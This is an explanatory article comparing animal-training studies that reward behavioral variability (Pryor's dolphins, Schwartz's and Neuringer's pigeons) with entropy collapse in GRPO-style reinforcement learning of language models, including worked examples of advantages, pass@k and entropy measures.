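# Rewarding variability in animals and the loss of entropy in language model reinforcement learning

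## What reward and variability mean for an animal and for a language model

Reward makes some behavior more frequent and also affects how much behavior varies. In the 1960s, trainers at an oceanarium in Hawaii rewarded a dolphin with fish for new movements, and the dolphin began to invent them, as Pryor and Chase recount in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014). By contrast, language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually vary their word choices less when developers reward them for correct answers. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that this variation drops sharply early in training. Researchers call the drop entropy collapse, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that a growing literature treats it as a critical problem for the whole method.

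The dolphin trainers rewarded novelty, while the language model developers rewarded correctness, which may explain most of the difference in results. But reward also acts on a dolphin and a model through different mechanisms, and psychologists and computer scientists measure variety differently.

### Reward in animals

Reinforcement means making a behavior more likely by following it with a reward. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, give three conditions for reinforcement, which they take from the psychologist A. C. Catania: the response has a consequence, the response occurs more often than it would without that consequence, and the consequence causes the increase.

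Reinforcement selects from behavior that already occurs. Nergaard and Holth compare it to natural selection and conclude that without a continuing source of variation, selection can only narrow the range of what already exists.

One source of variability is extinction, which means withholding reward from a behavior that used to earn it. The behavior eventually fades, but it usually becomes more varied first. A rat whose lever press no longer brings food may press harder or press somewhere else. Trainers use this effect sparingly. Pryor and Chase warn that an animal finds prolonged extinction aversive and may give up on the task.

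Shaping means rewarding successive approximations to a target. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn in a full circle first rewards any slight turn to the left. Once slight turns are common, some will be larger than others, and the trainer then rewards only the larger ones. Pryor and Chase cite a 1948 experiment in which a delay of half a second between response and reward could leave little or no learning. Trainers therefore mark the exact movement with a whistle or a click and bring the food afterwards.

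An animal's repertoire is the set of behaviors it already produces with measurable probability. Plain reinforcement shifts probability among these behaviors. Shaping can lead an animal to behaviors outside the repertoire, as long as each step is close enough to the last for the animal to produce it by chance.

### Reward in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. These probabilities are its policy. The software then samples by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any token, and an early divergence can lead to a different solution.

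Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make text that scored well more probable. The model before this training is called the base model. In the experiments relevant here, the score is a verifiable reward, which means an automatic check produces it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds. A program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution, as in mathematics, run the model's code against tests, or check a formal constraint, such as the layout of the answer. The reward is normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

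The reward arrives once, at the end of the text. In the usual setup, every token in an answer receives the same reward, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). If a model writes a thousand tokens and ends on the right number, all of them get equal credit, including any false starts. Unlike a trainer's whistle, this reward doesn't single out the step that mattered.

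A raw reward of 1 or 0 carries little information by itself, because an easy problem yields many 1s and a hard one few. Training algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, which is the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward for that prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict the average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a second network.

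1. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, often eight or more.
2. The automatic check scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers with a negative one.

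Two further terms restrain the update. Clipping limits the gain from moving a probability far from its value at the time of sampling. The other term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, usually the model that training began with.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a mathematics problem, three of them right and two wrong. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −1.22. Mroueh derives the general rule. If a fraction p of the group is right, then

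advantage of a right answer = +√((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(p / (1 − p))

The upward and downward pushes balance across the group, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also shows. The size of the push on each answer depends on p. With one right answer in a group of eight, that answer gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. With seven right answers, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

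GRPO therefore pushes down the probability of an unrewarded answer whenever another answer in its group earned a reward, and it pushes harder the better the others did. (Scoring a failure as −1 instead of 0, as some teams do, gives the same advantages after the subtraction and division.) In extinction, by contrast, an animal's unrewarded response weakens because it used to earn a reward and no longer does. GRPO's calculation does not use the model's history, and the same wrong answer can get a strong push, a weak one or none, depending on the other answers sampled with it.

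The model often learns nothing from a prompt because every answer in the group fails or every answer succeeds, so each score equals the average. The standard deviation is then zero, and software usually skips the prompt, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes. If the model solves a prompt one time in ten, all the answers get the same score in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run, with groups of four and a close variant of GRPO, in which 69% of the logged groups gave no learning signal. Training also can't reward an answer that the model never produces, just as a trainer can't reward a trick that a dolphin never performs.

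The group comparison involves only scores. Five copies of one correct solution and five different correct solutions look identical to the algorithm. It would be easy to conclude that reward for correctness must favor one solution over another, but Mroueh's analysis points the other way. He works out what GRPO without clipping would do if each round of training reached its exact optimum. The new policy multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct answer by one common factor, and cuts every wrong answer by another. Correct answers keep their proportions. A model that reached 70% of its correct answers by algebra and 30% by geometry would still do so afterwards. (An answer with a probability of zero would also stay at zero.)

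Real training departs from this ideal because it uses only a few samples per prompt. A correct method that doesn't appear among them isn't directly reinforced. The probabilities at each step must also add up to 1, so any increase for a sampled token reduces the total probability of the others. Zhu and colleagues point out that those others can include tokens that lead to a different correct answer. Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't by itself explain the narrowing, and the details of the update are a reasonable place to look for an explanation.

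Researchers follow the practical effects with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy figure, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard estimator. They sample a larger number n of answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

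where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56 / 252, or 22%, so the problem contributes 78% to pass@5. It contributes only 20% to pass@1.

An imaginary model that always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest scores 50% at pass@k for every k. Another that has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 20% at pass@1 and about 89% at pass@10. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat pass@1 as a measure of exploitation, meaning how reliably a model uses what it does best, and pass@k at large k as a measure of exploration. Pass@k at large k is also the closest measure of the model's repertoire, since it reflects how many problems the model has a realistic chance of solving at least once.

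### Two measures of variety

Psychologists who study variability in animals mostly use simple responses that a machine can count. A pigeon pecks a left or a right key four times, for instance, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different sequences. The usual summary is the U-value:

U = −(sum of p log2 p) / log2(N)

Here p is the share of trials on which the animal produced a given sequence, the sum runs over all the sequences, and N is the number of possible sequences. The numerator is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is measured in bits, and one toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If an animal chooses evenly among 16 sequences, the entropy is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the one chosen. Dividing by log2(N) scales the result to run from 0, for an animal that repeats one sequence, to 1, for an animal that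 uses all of them equally often.

Suppose a pigeon produces one sequence on 85% of trials and each of the other fifteen on 1%. The favorite contributes 0.85 × 0.234, or about 0.20 bits. The other fifteen each contribute 0.01 × 6.64, or about 1.00 bits in total. The entropy is 1.20 bits, and U is 1.20 / 4, or about 0.30. The pigeon produces all sixteen sequences, but its behavior has only about as much entropy as an even choice among two or three.

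Policy entropy applies the same formula to a language model's next token. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, write it as

H = −(sum of π log π)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If a model gave one token a probability of 85% and fifteen others 1% each, its entropy at that step would be the pigeon's 1.20 bits. Researchers average H over the tokens that the model writes. They seldom divide by the maximum, and many use natural logarithms, which make the numbers about 30% smaller, so a published policy entropy is not on the 0-to-1 scale of U.

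Both measures are Shannon entropy, but they are calculated over different things. A U-value pools all the trials of a session and ignores their order. In *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability*, Kong, McEwan and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 responses spread over four categories, once at random and once in the repeating cycle 1, 2, 3, 4. The cycle scored slightly higher (1.0, the maximum) than the random responses (0.98), because chance rarely produces exactly equal counts in a short run.

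The same thing happens with 16 sequences. The last column below shows the remaining uncertainty about the next sequence for an observer who knows the pattern and has watched the trials so far.

| Behavior over 16 possible sequences | Entropy (bits) | U | Uncertainty about the next sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 85%, fifteen at 1% each, in random order | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
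| Eight used equally, in random order | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| All sixteen used equally, in random order | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All sixteen in a fixed cycle | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Nergaard and Holth describe cycling in pigeons on lag schedules, under which a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last n. When n was 1 or 5, the birds settled after long training into regular rotations through a few sequences that met the rule, but when n was 10 they did not. Nergaard and Holth conclude that a U-value for a whole session does not by itself measure uncertainty. Also, a U of 0.75 can come from eight sequences used equally or from all sixteen used unequally. U-values therefore need to be supplemented with other measures, such as a count of the sequences used and a test of whether one predicts the next.

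Policy entropy does not have the first problem because it is conditional on the text so far. If a model produced the sixteen sequences in a fixed order, it would give nearly all the probability to one token at each step, and its policy entropy would be close to zero. A researcher can also read a model's probabilities directly, whereas a psychologist has to estimate an animal's from counts.

A weakness of policy entropy is that it doesn't distinguish variation in wording from variation in method. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore overstates the link when it calls policy entropy a direct proxy for the diversity of the reasoning paths that a model can sample. If a model chooses evenly among "so", "thus" and "hence" and then always writes the same algebra, the choice adds 1.58 bits at that token but no new method. Another model might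 choose evenly at the first token between an algebraic and a geometric solution, each 200 tokens long, and have no freedom after that. Its average entropy is only 1 / 200, or 0.005 bits per token, so it could look far more collapsed than the first model even though it has two methods.

Cao and colleagues instead use semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. For mathematics, they count two answers as equivalent if they end in the same result. This excludes differences in method as well as wording, so a model that always reached the right number would have a semantic entropy of zero even if it used ten different methods.

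## The dolphins rewarded for doing something new

Calculating a U-value requires a fixed list of possible responses, such as the sixteen sequences of four pecks. The best-known experiment on rewarding novelty had no such list, because the dolphin could do anything it was able to do in a tank. Karen Pryor, the head trainer at the Sea Life Park oceanarium in Hawaii, published it in 1969 with Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly as *The Creative Porpoise*. The animals were rough-toothed dolphins (*Steno bredanensis*). Pryor and Chase explain that the title follows Kenneth Norris, a biologist who advised the park and called all small cetaceans porpoises. Biologists now use that word only for a separate group.

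### Malia's public shows

The experiment grew out of a stage demonstration. Pryor and another trainer, Ingrid Kang, felt that their show had become too polished, so they decided to let audiences see the first step in training a dolphin, in which the trainer rewards something the animal does spontaneously until it repeats it on purpose. *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) retells the events from Pryor's 1975 memoir.

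Malia, an experienced performer, swam out and waited for a cue. When none came, she slapped the water with her tail, as annoyed dolphins do. The trainers gave her a fish, and she kept slapping her tail for the rest of the show. At the next show, the trainers stopped rewarding tail slaps. Malia eventually breached, throwing herself out of the water and landing on her side. The trainers rewarded that instead, and she breached until the show ended. At each later show, they withheld fish for the behavior they had last rewarded and waited for a different one.

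After fourteen shows in three days, the trainers had nearly run out of ordinary dolphin behaviors to reward. At the fifteenth, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air. She got a fish and did it a dozen more times. At the next show she tried the coast again, then a few other things, and when none of them earned a fish, she leapt backwards in an upside-down arc. Over the next few weeks she swam in corkscrews and swam upside down at the bottom of the tank, drawing long curves in the silt with the tip of her dorsal fin.

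Pryor later told the story differently. In *Creative Dolphins* (Pryor, 2020), the first tail slap and the first upside-down glide come about a minute apart in one session. The discrepancy matters because Malia has fourteen shows in the longer version to learn that previously rewarded behavior no longer earns a reward, but almost no time to learn anything in the shorter one.

Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist at the research institute next to the park, thought that the dolphin had needed the series of sessions to learn the rule. A dolphin that earns fish for tail slaps on Monday would naturally conclude that tail slaps earn fish, which is no longer true on Tuesday. It can discover the rule only by comparing several sessions. Pryor's memoir states the rule as "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable." Bateson called this deutero-learning, which means learning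 the pattern behind a series of learning problems. He urged the trainers to repeat the procedure with another dolphin and record it properly, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work.

### Hou's sessions

The second dolphin, Hou, was a young female who had never performed in a show. She already knew that a whistle meant food. Pryor remembers her as timid and slow to learn.

The plan was to reward a different type of movement in each session. In the 1969 paper, a movement counted as novel if it was "not part of the normal swimming action of the animal." When the trainer saw one, she blew a short whistle during the movement and then threw a small fish. Three people watched every session: the trainer, a second observer above the water and a third who looked through the glass from below. Headsets and microphones recorded their comments and the whistle on a single tape. The team transcribed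 the tape in 15-second intervals to produce a running count of Hou's responses. Pryor and Chase mention such records for 32 sessions but say training ended after 33, without explaining the difference.

The definition of novelty is loose enough to include a tail slap, though dolphins slap their tails whenever they are annoyed. *Operant Variability*, a 2002 review by the psychologist Allen Neuringer, uses "novel" only for responses that nobody has observed before, usually in that individual and sometimes in its whole group. By that standard, the trainers rewarded both novel movements and merely unusual ones.

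Hou mostly repeated herself for fourteen sessions. She opened each session with whatever had earned fish in the last one, and when it failed she circled the tank. In one early session the trainer stopped rewarding porpoising, a smooth leap out of the water and back in. Hou leapt in front of the trainer, landed upside down, righted herself, swam a large circle and returned to leap again. She did this 25 times in 12.5 minutes without earning a fish. Then she stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet, and the trainer rewarded that. Pryor and Chase cite the episode as an example of how withholding reward makes behavior more variable, although Hou did something new only after 25 nearly identical circuits.

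In session 15 Hou tried three behaviors that had earned fish before, without success. She went back to circling, this time with a tail slap, and the trainer rewarded the slap. She made 17 of them. After a ten-minute break, session 16 began, and Hou became very active as soon as the trainer appeared. She opened with twisting breaches and midair somersaults. By the end she had produced eight types of behavior, four of them completely new: the somersault, which she did 44 times, an upside-down tail slap, a sideways swipe of the tail and an aerial spin. (Pryor and Chase place this on the sixteenth day of training, but Guddemi reports two or three sessions a day.)

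Hou kept producing new behaviors in the sessions that followed. Training ended when her movements became too complex for the trainers to reliably tell apart or describe, so her record doesn't show how much more her behavior might have varied.

Hou's new movements were within the range that trainers had observed in her species, while Malia's were unlike anything these trainers had seen in any dolphin. But Malia's case can't establish that reward added movements to her repertoire, because fishermen had caught her at sea and nobody knows what she did there. Guddemi argues that the procedure released a creativity the dolphins already had, and gave them a new approach to their situation but not necessarily new abilities.

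Both animals kept inventing new behaviors outside the sessions. They opened gates and let each other out, and Hou learned to leap the partitions between tanks, which captive dolphins seldom do. Malia once jumped out of the water, skidded across six feet of wet pavement and tapped a trainer on the ankle with her snout. Pryor recalls that Malia first jumped onto the deck unprompted. Kang then taught her to do it on a hand signal, and she never did it spontaneously again.

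### Whether the reward acted on novelty

Psychologists have often cited Hou's sessions as proof that reward can act on novelty itself, so that an animal learns to do new things as a rat learns to press a lever. Holth (2012) re-examined the 1969 report in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and concluded that it leaves this interpretation questionable. Holth's companion article, *Variability as an Operant?*, gives an alternative. (An operant is a class of behavior controlled by its consequences.) New behavior typically appears during extinction, when an old behavior is no longer rewarded. The trainer then rewards one of the new movements, and the animal repeats it until the reward for it stops too. Each step involves a specific movement gaining or losing reward, so the animal does not have to learn that novelty itself is rewarded.

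Holth illustrates the repetition with a rat from his laboratory. The rat could make four different responses, such as pressing a lever or poking its nose into a light beam. Each response produced water only if the rat had made the other three since it last made that one. After many sessions, the rat cycled smoothly through all four. The experimenters then hung a chain from the ceiling, and the rat pulled it almost at once and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times instead of trying other new things.

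Hou's first fifteen sessions fit this account well. She began each one by repeating the last rewarded movement, and her new movements came after a run of failures. Malia's first two rewarded behaviors, the tail slap and the breach, were both signs of frustration. Resurgence, in which behaviors that used to work return when a more recent one fails, can also explain the three old behaviors that Hou tried in session 15. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, lists the dolphin study among cases of resurgence.

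The trainers also broke their own rule. To keep Hou responding, they sometimes rewarded behaviors that had already earned fish in earlier sessions. When she got stuck circling, they sometimes shaped a movement to interrupt it, and they might reward that movement once more in the next session so that it wouldn't fade. The 1969 paper illustrates four "novel" behaviors, and one of them, a tail walk, came from shaping. The trainers also threw Hou extra fish, without the whistle, to keep her on good terms with them. Bateson recalled that when the scientists objected, the trainer replied, "But I will lose the porpoise if I don't."

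These exceptions weaken the claim that rewarding novelty was enough to produce the result. Hou received fish for new movements, for some old ones, and sometimes regardless of behavior. The study also had no yoked control, a dolphin given the same fish at the same times whatever it did. The free fish may have been essential, because without them Hou might have stopped trying before session 16 and only swum in circles.

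Session 16 is the hardest part of the record for Holth to explain. The previous session had ended with rewarded tail slaps. If Hou had learned only about specific movements, she should have opened with more tail slaps and varied her behavior once they failed. Instead, she opened with breaches and somersaults. Holth notes that extinction speeds up with repetition, so after fifteen rounds Hou might have dropped the tail slap almost immediately. Resurgence could account for the four old behaviors in session 16. Neither effect explains very well why four new behaviors also appeared in that session, when Hou had earlier needed 12.5 minutes to find one.

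Hou therefore probably did learn something about the sessions as a series, but it need not have involved novelty. A simpler rule, "do something other than last time," would have worked nearly as well. A dolphin that follows it will eventually use up its familiar movements and arrive at unfamiliar ones. Later experiments bear on this possibility, because most of them rewarded animals or children only for doing something different from what they had done recently.

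### Reward for difference in children, birds and other dolphins

Elizabeth Goetz and Donald Baer tried this with three preschool girls in 1973, in *Social Control of Form Diversity and the Emergence of New Forms in Children's Blockbuilding*. A teacher sat with each girl as she played with blocks and enthusiastically praised her whenever she built a form, such as an arch or a tower, that she hadn't yet built in that session. In another phase the teacher praised only repeated forms. The girls built more kinds of form when the teacher praised difference than when she praised repetition, so praise by itself didn't cause the variety. They also built forms they had never built in any earlier session at a higher rate when the teacher praised difference, even though a form only had to be new to that session to earn praise. The design is stronger than Hou's because the experimenters could switch the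 effect on and off. It still doesn't rule out Holth's explanation, because the teacher withheld praise for repeated forms whenever she was praising new ones.

In a 1997 experiment with budgerigars, Kazuchika Manabe, John Staddon and J. Mark Cleaveland replaced the human judge with a computer, which analyzed each call and delivered food only if the call differed enough from up to three calls before it. Pryor and Chase report that the birds changed and recombined calls they already had. One bird met the requirement without changing its calls, by pecking the wall of the chamber. Pryor and Chase argue that the wall-pecking shows that a rule about difference can produce true novelty as well as recombination. But budgerigars already peck, so the bird had found a new use for an old movement.

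Several aquariums have since given dolphins the same kind of training. Trainers at Dolphin Cove in Florida taught three male bottlenose dolphins a "vary" signal, and *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited* (Kuczaj and Eskelinen, 2014) analyzes the results. Each time the signal appeared, the dolphin had to do something it hadn't yet done in that session, but it could use a trick it already knew. Kuczaj and Eskelinen call this "more of a memory task" than a creativity task, because the dolphin has to keep track of what it has already done.

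Two of the dolphins learned the rule in 69 sessions, and the third in 74. To pass, a dolphin had to produce at least three different behaviors without a repeat in each of four consecutive sessions. If a dolphin started opening its sessions with a set routine, the trainers did not reward that routine. In the tests that followed, each trial continued until the dolphin repeated itself or the trainer stopped.

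| | Leo | Alfonz | Kimbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test trials | 59 | 54 | 48 |
| Average number of different behaviors per trial | 9.6 | 7.2 | between 5 and 6 |
| Longest run without a repeat | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of behaviors that trainers had never rewarded before | about two-thirds | about half | about a quarter |

The last row is striking because the dolphins could have passed using only tricks that had been rewarded before. An earlier dolphin that Louis Herman studied under a similar rule produced 72 different behaviors, 38 of which had never been rewarded before. *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss, 2019) reports the same outcome for two dolphins at the National Aquarium in Baltimore. Their trainers rewarded only "different" behavior and got novel behavior as well.

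Much of this novelty consists of new combinations. Kuczaj and Eskelinen counted a behavior as creative if trainers had never rewarded it, so a familiar whistle combined with a familiar wave could qualify. Leo and Alfonz often added to what they had just done. A dolphin might make a sound, then repeat it while swimming in a circle, then do both while spitting. Another common method was to keep the first element and change the rest, for example by whistling and waving a flipper, then whistling and sinking, then whistling and rolling over. Recombination can produce elaborate behaviors, and Leo's most complex one had ten components. Malia's drawing in the silt was a different kind of achievement because it didn't obviously come from parts that a trainer had rewarded.

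In the largest of these studies, individual dolphins performed very differently under the same rule. Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, tested twelve bottlenose dolphins at a marine institute in Honduras, where trainers had taught an "innovate" hand signal on and off since 2005. A response was correct if the dolphin hadn't already made it in that session, and a test ended after three errors in a row. The dolphins were right 47% of the time on average, with single sessions ranging from 8% to 100%, and averaged 3.4 correct responses before a repeat. Four dolphins were right on more than half of their trials, and Yeater and colleagues suggest that the other eight had only partly mastered the task. Several dolphins also invented behaviors that their trainers had never taught them to perform on a signal,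 including new ways of releasing bubbles.

Single low-energy actions, such as a sound or a brief movement of one flipper, made up 34% of the dolphins' responses, while single high-energy actions, such as leaps, made up 13%. During training, the dolphins had earned more fish, along with clapping and dancing, for a response very unlike the ones before it, and as little as one small fish for a similar one. In the tests, every correct response earned about the same amount, so a dolphin gained nothing extra by leaping instead of making a new sound.

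## The pigeons rewarded for not repeating themselves

In the dolphin studies, a person had to judge whether a movement was different enough to earn a fish. When a pigeon pecks a left key (L) and a right key (R), a computer can make that judgment by comparing each sequence of pecks with earlier ones. The psychologist Barry Schwartz used this setup in the early 1980s and concluded that reward could not make behavior more variable. Later experiments overturned that conclusion, but psychologists still disagree about what the pigeons learned.

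### Why Schwartz's pigeons failed

Schwartz's pigeons faced a five-by-five grid of lights. Each trial began with the top left light on. A peck on one key moved the light one step right, and a peck on the other moved it one step down. The pigeon got food when the light reached the bottom right corner, which took exactly four pecks on each key. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food.

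At first the order of the pecks didn't matter. Schwartz reported in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (1980) that 70 different sequences led to food, yet each of 12 pigeons developed one dominant sequence. Most birds trained this way pecked four times on one key and then four times on the other, which requires only one move between keys. The rule resembles a language model's reward for correct answers, because every correct sequence earned the same food. The pigeons' behavior differed from Mroueh's idealized model, which would have kept all 70 sequences in their original proportions.

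Schwartz then added a second requirement, that each sequence differ from the one on the trial before. The share of trials that ended in food fell from 66% to 36%. He suspected that earlier training had made the birds' behavior too rigid, so he repeated the test with untrained birds. Next he taught these birds to alternate between two particular sequences, then again required each sequence to differ from the last. Continuing to alternate would have earned food on every trial. But *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982) reports that no pigeon in either experiment produced more than a few different sequences or obtained more than half of the possible food.

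Schwartz concluded that earlier successes must have had other causes. Perhaps the children in the block-building study had taken the teacher's praise as an instruction, and perhaps the dolphins had varied their movements because the trainers kept withholding fish.

In 1985 Page and Neuringer found that Schwartz's procedure penalized random pecking because it required exactly four pecks on each key. Eight random pecks can produce 256 sequences, but only 70 of them contain four pecks on each key, so a random responder should succeed on about 27% of trials. Their simulation, in which a computer chose left or right at random, succeeded on 29%. Schwartz's pigeons succeeded on 36%, so a bird that switched to pecking at random would have earned less food.

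Page and Neuringer then dropped the requirement of four pecks per key, so a sequence only had to differ from what came just before. Their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. When they restored the requirement, the birds failed as Schwartz's had. Schwartz reviewed the new evidence in 1988 and accepted that reward could produce random-looking behavior in pigeons.

Nergaard and Holth point out, however, that dropping the requirement raised the amount of food the birds earned but not the variety of their behavior. In the first experiment, the percentage of different sequences per session was almost the same with and without the requirement. In a closer replication of Schwartz's procedure, variety was higher with the requirement. Page and Neuringer had explained why variable birds went unrewarded under Schwartz's rule, but they still had to show that reward could make a bird more variable.

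Schwartz's rule also had a loophole. After a failed trial, a bird's favorite sequence counted as different again, so a bird could alternate between LLLLL, which ended the trial without food, and LLLLRRRR, which earned food. This let it collect food on half of its trials with a single successful sequence. Without the four-and-four requirement, a bird had to use at least two.

### Stricter rules

Two sequences are still very few. To demand more, Page and Neuringer raised the lag, which is the number of previous sequences that the current one must differ from. If a trial allows N possible sequences, a random responder passes Lag n with probability

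(1 − 1/N)^n

The table gives the results for three trial lengths.

| Pecks per trial | Possible sequences | Lag 1 | Lag 3 | Lag 5 | Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 82% | 72% | 4% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 46% |
| 8 | 256 | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 82% |

The pigeons pecked eight times per trial. The percentage of different sequences rose as the lag, the number of previous sequences the computer compared each new one with, went from 5 to 25, then fell slightly at 50. At Lag 50, the comparison included sequences from the end of the previous session. A pigeon is unlikely to remember 50 sequences of eight pecks, so it probably wasn't avoiding them one by one. Neuringer proposes instead that animals have an internal source of randomness and that reward controls when they use it.

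With easier rules, animals do seem to use memory. Budgerigars that had to vary their songs sang mainly two songs at Lag 1 and three at Lag 2. In a 1993 experiment, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for whichever short sequences they had lately used least. With two-peck sequences, the birds settled into the repeating pattern RRLL, which uses all four possible pairs equally. With three-peck sequences, the equivalent pattern was RRRLRLLL, but the birds didn't learn it, and their pecking came to look random.

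A weakness of lag schedules is that they ignore everything before the last n trials. Two other kinds of rule use a longer record.

A least-frequent schedule rewards only the response that the animal has made least often in the recent past. Donald Blough introduced it in 1966 for the pauses between a pigeon's pecks. He sorted the pauses by length into 16 ranges, chosen so that a bird pecking at random moments would use each range equally often. A pigeon got food only if its latest pause fell in the range it had used least in its last 150 pecks. The birds' pecking came close to a random process such as radioactive decay, although they made too many very short pauses, and long pauses tended to follow long ones.

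A threshold schedule rewards every response whose share of all responses is below a set limit. In a 1998 experiment, Denney and Neuringer gave rats food for a sequence of four lever presses if that sequence made up less than 5% of the running total of sequences. If all 16 possible sequences were equally common, each would make up 6.25%, so a rat earned food only for sequences that had lately fallen below an equal share. After each reward, the computer multiplied all the counts by 0.95, so earlier sequences lost half their weight after about 14 rewards.

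### Withheld food and the yoked control

All of these rules involve withholding food, which can by itself make behavior more variable. In 1951 Antonitis rewarded rats for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal opening 50 centimeters wide. The rats gradually limited their pokes to one or a few places, but the pokes spread out again when the rewards stopped.

Neuroscience News' *Edge of Chaos* describes a recent University of Iowa experiment that tested whether reward makes pigeons repeat one response and drop the alternatives. The birds kept some of their variety, so reward doesn't always narrow behavior completely.

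Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) cite studies of pigeons, rats and people in which extinction increased variation. They warn that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because an animal in extinction expects less food, receives less food and responds at a different rate. Any of these could change how much its behavior varies. Pigeons on a demanding lag schedule also miss some of their food, so their variability might come from the missed food rather than the rule.

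Page and Neuringer tested this with a yoked control. They first trained pigeons at Lag 50 and recorded which trials ended in food. In the yoked sessions, each bird got food on the same trials as in its own Lag 50 sessions (the first, fifth and eighth, for example), whatever sequence it pecked. The bird still had to complete eight pecks per trial, but it no longer had to vary them.

Neuringer and Jensen (2012) report in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* that variability fell markedly when the yoked phase began, rose when Lag 50 returned, and fell again in a second yoked phase. The difference appeared whether the researchers analyzed single pecks, pairs or triplets. Several other laboratories have repeated the result. A general shortage of food therefore can't account for the variability at Lag 50.

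Grunow and Neuringer came to a similar conclusion in 2002 by changing how often rats could earn food. They trained four groups, each with a different minimum level of variability. At first a rat earned food every time it met its requirement, then at most once a minute, and finally only about once every five minutes. If missing food were the main cause of variability, all four groups should have become more variable. The group with the easiest requirement did, slightly. The group with the strictest requirement became slightly less variable, and the two middle groups didn't change. The requirement affected variability more than the frequency of food did.

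### Varying on cue and by choice

Animals can learn to press a lever for food only when a light is on. Page and Neuringer asked whether a cue could control variability in the same way. Pigeons earned food for five-peck sequences that met a Lag 10 rule when the keys were one color, and only for the sequence LRRLL when the keys were another. The birds learned to vary with the first color and repeat with the second, and they switched when the experimenters swapped the colors. Souza and Abreu-Rodrigues (2010) list this among six studies of how cues affect varying and repeating, and treat them as further evidence that variability is an operant.

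A pigeon in this experiment might have learned only to peck LRRLL with the second color, and otherwise pecked without any pattern. Denney and Neuringer ruled this out using rats that had to vary their sequences when one cue was present. When the other cue was present, the rats got food equally often whatever sequence they pressed. The rats varied much more with the first cue. When the experimenters removed the cues but kept the rules, variability settled at the same intermediate level under both rules.

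Animals also divide their behavior between varying and repeating according to how much each is rewarded. In a 1992 experiment, Neuringer gave pigeons trials of four pecks. A sequence counted as varied if it differed from each of the previous three, and as repeated if it matched any of them. About every 30 seconds, the computer made food available for one kind of sequence, and the food stayed available until the bird produced that kind. The larger the share of food Neuringer assigned to variation, the more often the birds varied. Pigeons follow much the same pattern when they choose between two ordinary keys. The share of varied sequences did not exactly match the share of food, partly because a bird that pecks at random will repeat one of its last three sequences on about 18% of trials.

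Reward can even make some features of a behavior vary while others stay the same. In a study by Ross and Neuringer (2002), people were told only to earn points by drawing rectangles on a computer screen. One group had to vary the location and shape but keep the size about the same. A second group had to keep the shape the same, and a third the location, while varying the other two features. All three groups learned their task within 300 drawings, and many participants couldn't say what the rule was.

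One result sets variability apart from most rewarded behavior. Cherot, Jones and Neuringer (1996) gave rats food only after every fourth success. Seven rats had to vary their sequences and seven had to repeat them. As food approached, the repeating rats became more accurate, while the varying rats became less accurate because they repeated themselves more. The varying rats were still far more variable overall. Neuringer and Jensen conclude that rewarding variation with food raises variability overall, but expecting the food lowers it just before the food comes. Nergaard and Holth add that other researchers found a stronger effect with larger rewards.

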